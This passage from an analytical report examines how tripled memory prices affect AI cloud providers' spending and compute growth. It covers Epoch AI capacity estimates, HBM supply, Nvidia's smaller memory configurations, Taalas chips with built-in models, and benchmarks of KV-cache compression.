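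TrendForce's 47% share for memory gives a much larger price effect. At the old prices, the providers' 2026 spending would be about $670 billion, 44% more than in 2025, instead of $920 billion. This assumes that an eighth of the memory spending goes to HBM, whose price hardly changed, and the rest to memory that tripled in price. With 31% more AI servers, that 44% increase leaves only about 10% for everything else. The real increase in the providers' purchases is probably closer to 72%, although Microsoft made its estimate before prices had finished rising.

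### What happens when memory prices triple

Suppose a provider has $100 million to spend on systems that cost $1 million each, and memory makes up 20% of that cost. It can buy 100 systems. If memory prices triple and nothing else changes, the memory in each system rises from $200,000 to $600,000, and the system costs $1.4 million. The same budget buys 71 systems, and the provider would need $140 million to buy 100.

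The result depends heavily on the starting share, as the table shows.

| Memory's share before the rise | Cost of a system after it | Systems for $100 million | Memory's share after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $1.16 million | 86 | 21% |
| 20% | $1.40 million | 71 | 43% |
| 30% | $1.60 million | 62 | 56% |

The first row uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that memory made up 8% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2023 and 2024. If providers kept buying the same mix of equipment, memory prices would have to rise about tenfold to bring that share to 47%. Prices haven't risen nearly that much, so either providers are also buying more memory relative to other equipment, or TrendForce measures the share differently.

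### Growth in computing capacity

Epoch AI estimates computing capacity from chip sales. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second with an H100's. By this measure, capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The data end in 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices.

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. It expected similar growth in 2026, or at least two- to threefold. That forecast assumes that cloud companies' spending grows roughly 70% and that AI chips continue to become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

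If the total tripled in 2025, Epoch AI's figures imply that buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. The table combines this figure with the spending estimates above, assuming that purchases in 2026 grow with the nine providers' spending at constant prices and that each dollar buys 30% more computing.

| Spending growth without price rises | Added in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Total at end of 2026 | Growth in total |
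|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (no price effect) | 34 million | 54 million | 2.7 times |
| 72% (Microsoft's price effect) | 30 million | 50 million | 2.5 times |
| 44% (TrendForce's memory share) | 25 million | 45 million | 2.2 times |

A large price effect lowers the growth multiple by only about 0.5, because so much of the existing capacity is new. The last row assumes that chips become no more cost-effective, and total capacity still nearly doubles.

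These estimates may be too low. For 2025, the same method (70% more spending and 30% more computing per dollar) gives 2.2-fold growth in computing purchases, but Epoch AI found 2.7-fold growth. The method also assumes that all buyers' purchases grow at the nine providers' rate. This is a reasonable approximation, since the five American companies among the nine owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

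Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

A more serious problem is that an H100-equivalent measures arithmetic but not memory. The B200 and B300 count the same, although the B300 has about 50% more HBM. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the unit as an imperfect proxy for real performance. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when they generate text, so capacity for long conversations could grow more slowly than these figures suggest, especially if chip makers start including less memory.

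In 2027, HBM supply may limit growth more than money does. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM bit shipments will grow 50–60% that year, still too little to meet demand. That is below the 73% calculated earlier from HBM's share of DRAM output, but it barely changes the estimate that memory spending will grow about 1.8-fold. If computing sales grew only as fast as HBM shipments, total capacity would again almost double.

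### Paying more for the same chips

TrendForce described higher prices from Nvidia and other suppliers as one response to expensive memory, and that response has already started. Ford and King (2026) report in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* that in August, the companies that assemble servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle told customers that prices of servers with Nvidia chips would rise by more than 15% in many cases. The increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027, including Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell models, and depend on how much memory a system has. They relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia did not respond to their questions.

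Hyperscalers will spend roughly $220 billion on Nvidia products in 2026, by the previous section's estimate. A 15% price increase on those products would directly cost them about $33 billion, less than 4% of the nine providers' capital spending that year.

In the example above, memory was 43% of the system's cost after prices tripled. Extra money raises that share only if more than 43% of it goes to memory makers.

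Cloud providers can pass some of these costs on to their customers. Liu, in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*, reports that many providers have raised prices for AI developers because servers cost more. Epoch AI estimated that hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and attributed the rise to a shortage of computing as OpenAI and Anthropic expanded. Higher rental prices make it easier for providers to keep buying expensive memory.

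### Fitting less memory

Buyers can also order less memory with each system. According to TrendForce, cloud providers and server makers cut RDIMM capacity in the first half of 2026, before Nvidia decided to halve the low-power DRAM in its Vera Rubin systems.

According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise*, the low-power DRAM in a full rack would have cost about $1.2 million, and Nvidia's smaller configuration costs as little as $586,000. An earlier estimate put all memory at 29% of the rack's cost. If the $1.2 million comes from the same estimate, the full rack would have cost at least $4.1 million, so the change saves at most about 15% of the rack's cost.

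In the worked example, halving the memory in each system cuts its cost from $1.4 million to $1.1 million. The $100 million budget then buys 91 systems instead of 71, almost as many as before the price rise. Each system has memory for fewer or shorter conversations, so the provider hasn't recovered all the computing it lost.

#### Rubin Ultra

Nvidia may also cut the HBM on a future chip, Rubin Ultra. Until mid-2026, it planned to use twelve-layer stacks of HBM4e, the generation after HBM4. In the third quarter, it began considering eight-layer HBM4e, and HBM4 with either eight or twelve layers. TrendForce reported on 4 August that Nvidia had not decided, and that several cloud providers were considering less HBM for the AI chips they design themselves.

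The number of layers and the generation of HBM affect the chip differently. A stack with eight layers instead of twelve holds a third less memory if the dies have the same capacity. The same supply of dies then makes 50% more stacks, enough for 50% more GPUs. Fewer layers don't necessarily make the memory slower, because a stack's speed depends on how many data connections it has and how fast each one runs.

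The choice between HBM4 and HBM4e does affect speed. TrendForce expects 14–16 gigabits a second per connection with HBM4e, compared with 11–12 with improved HBM4. Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is higher speed, so TrendForce expects Nvidia to save memory by removing layers. Memory makers still have to prove that HBM4e works reliably and produce it in volume. If they are late, Nvidia may have to use the slower HBM4.

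### Chips with a model built in

A more radical way to save memory is to build a chip for a single AI model. The Canadian company Taalas puts the model's weights into the pattern of transistors and wires on the chip, where the arithmetic happens. The chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory, so it needs no HBM.

Taalas's first chip, HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, the company's chief executive, claims that it generates 17,000 tokens a second for one user, nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. The speed comparison used requests and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, far fewer than the 100,000 an agent may need.

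Long conversations are harder because they still need a key-value cache. According to kaitchup's newsletter article *Taalas HC1*, the chip keeps its cache in a small amount of on-chip memory. Nvidia's Groq 3, which also relies on on-chip memory, could hold only about a fiftieth of the cache that MiniMax-M2.7 needs for a 100,000-token conversation. The cache of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would fit, so models with very small caches would suit this kind of chip much better.

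The main disadvantage is that the chip can't switch to another model, though owners can change the length of conversation it allows and adjust the model with a small set of additional weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* points out that Llama 3.1 dates from mid-2024 and that its 8-billion-parameter version can even run, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. Taalas also had to store the weights in three and six bits, which lowered the quality of the answers.

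Each new model requires a new chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, which the company says takes about two months. Its next chip, HC2, is for models of around 20 billion parameters, so a model the size of M2.7 would need about a dozen of them. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, but few AI models stay in demand that long, so a provider would have to earn back the cost of a chip with a built-in model much sooner.

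In August, AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. That suggests chips with a model built in would handle steady demand for that model, while GPUs would run everything else. If this approach works at scale, it would lower memory's share of spending, but it's unlikely to affect many of the systems that providers buy in 2027.

### Compressing the cache

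Software can reduce memory needs without new hardware. Quantization stores each number in the cache with fewer bits. Other methods delete tokens that seem unimportant or merge them with their neighbours.

*Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) compares several methods on two small models. KIVI and TurboQuant use quantization, SnapKV deletes tokens, and CaM merges them. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and higher scores are better.

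| | Reduction in cache size | Answering questions from several documents | Summarising news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | – | 55.7 | 27.2 |
| KIVI, 4-bit | 3.2 times | 56.0 | 27.0 |
| KIVI, 2-bit | 5.3 times | 54.4 | 27.0 |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | 3.8 times | 56.1 | 16.2 |
| SnapKV | 4 times | 59.2 | 23.0 |
| CaM | 1–14 times | 59.8 | 17.6 |

Four-bit KIVI uses a quarter as many bits per number as the full cache, but it makes the cache only 3.2 times smaller because it also stores two scaling values for each group of 32 numbers. These values add about one bit per number.

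CaM compresses the cache only after every 32 generated tokens, so it saved almost nothing on tasks with short answers. Yet it scored four points higher than the full cache on the document questions, probably because the methods ran on different software. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the large losses on summaries are harder to dismiss. Summaries draw on the whole text, and deleting or merging tokens loses some of it.

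The evidence that TurboQuant produces poor summaries comes from a single run of one version of the software. *AnchorKV* (2026) found that TurboQuant performed close to the full cache at 3.5 bits per number but could not shrink the cache fivefold. AnchorKV's own method reached 20-fold compression and scored better than competing methods at tenfold. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports 4- to 20-fold compression for the methods it covers. One of them, ZipCache, shrank the cache about fivefold with a 0.38% loss of accuracy.

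Easy tests can make compression look better than it is. In *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026), five models using a two-bit cache found a single hidden fact every time in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. But the simpler methods compared also scored 100%, so the test did not distinguish between them. On a similar test with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, *VQKV* (2026) reported clear losses for competing methods, including four-bit KIVI, but none for its own method.

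The savings can still be large. A Rubin GPU that holds M2.7's weights has about 58 GB of HBM left over, enough for two conversations of 100,000 tokens. With a cache 3.2 times smaller, the GPU could hold seven such conversations, and with 20-fold compression, about 45. Models that already have compact caches, such as V4.1-Flash, would gain less.

### Which responses would lower memory's share?

The table returns to the system that cost $1 million before memory prices tripled.

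| Response | Systems | Total spending | Memory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the higher memory price | 100 | $140 million | 43% |
| Also pay suppliers 15% more, none of it for memory | 100 | $161 million | 37% |
| Halve the memory in each system | 100 | $110 million | 27% |
| Halve it and use the saved memory in more systems | 200 | $220 million | 27% |

Higher supplier prices can lower memory's share of spending only by making everything else more expensive. Smaller memory configurations lower it directly, as would chips with built-in models. Cache compression would let providers serve more users with the same systems, but it wouldn't change memory's share until they had enough spare memory to order less.

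The last row matters most during a shortage. If memory makers can sell everything they produce, putting less memory in each system may not reduce providers' total spending on memory. Providers can build more systems from the same supply, so they spend more on processors, buildings and power. They are unlikely to get close to twice as many systems in 2027, because Nvidia expects its own supply to remain limited.
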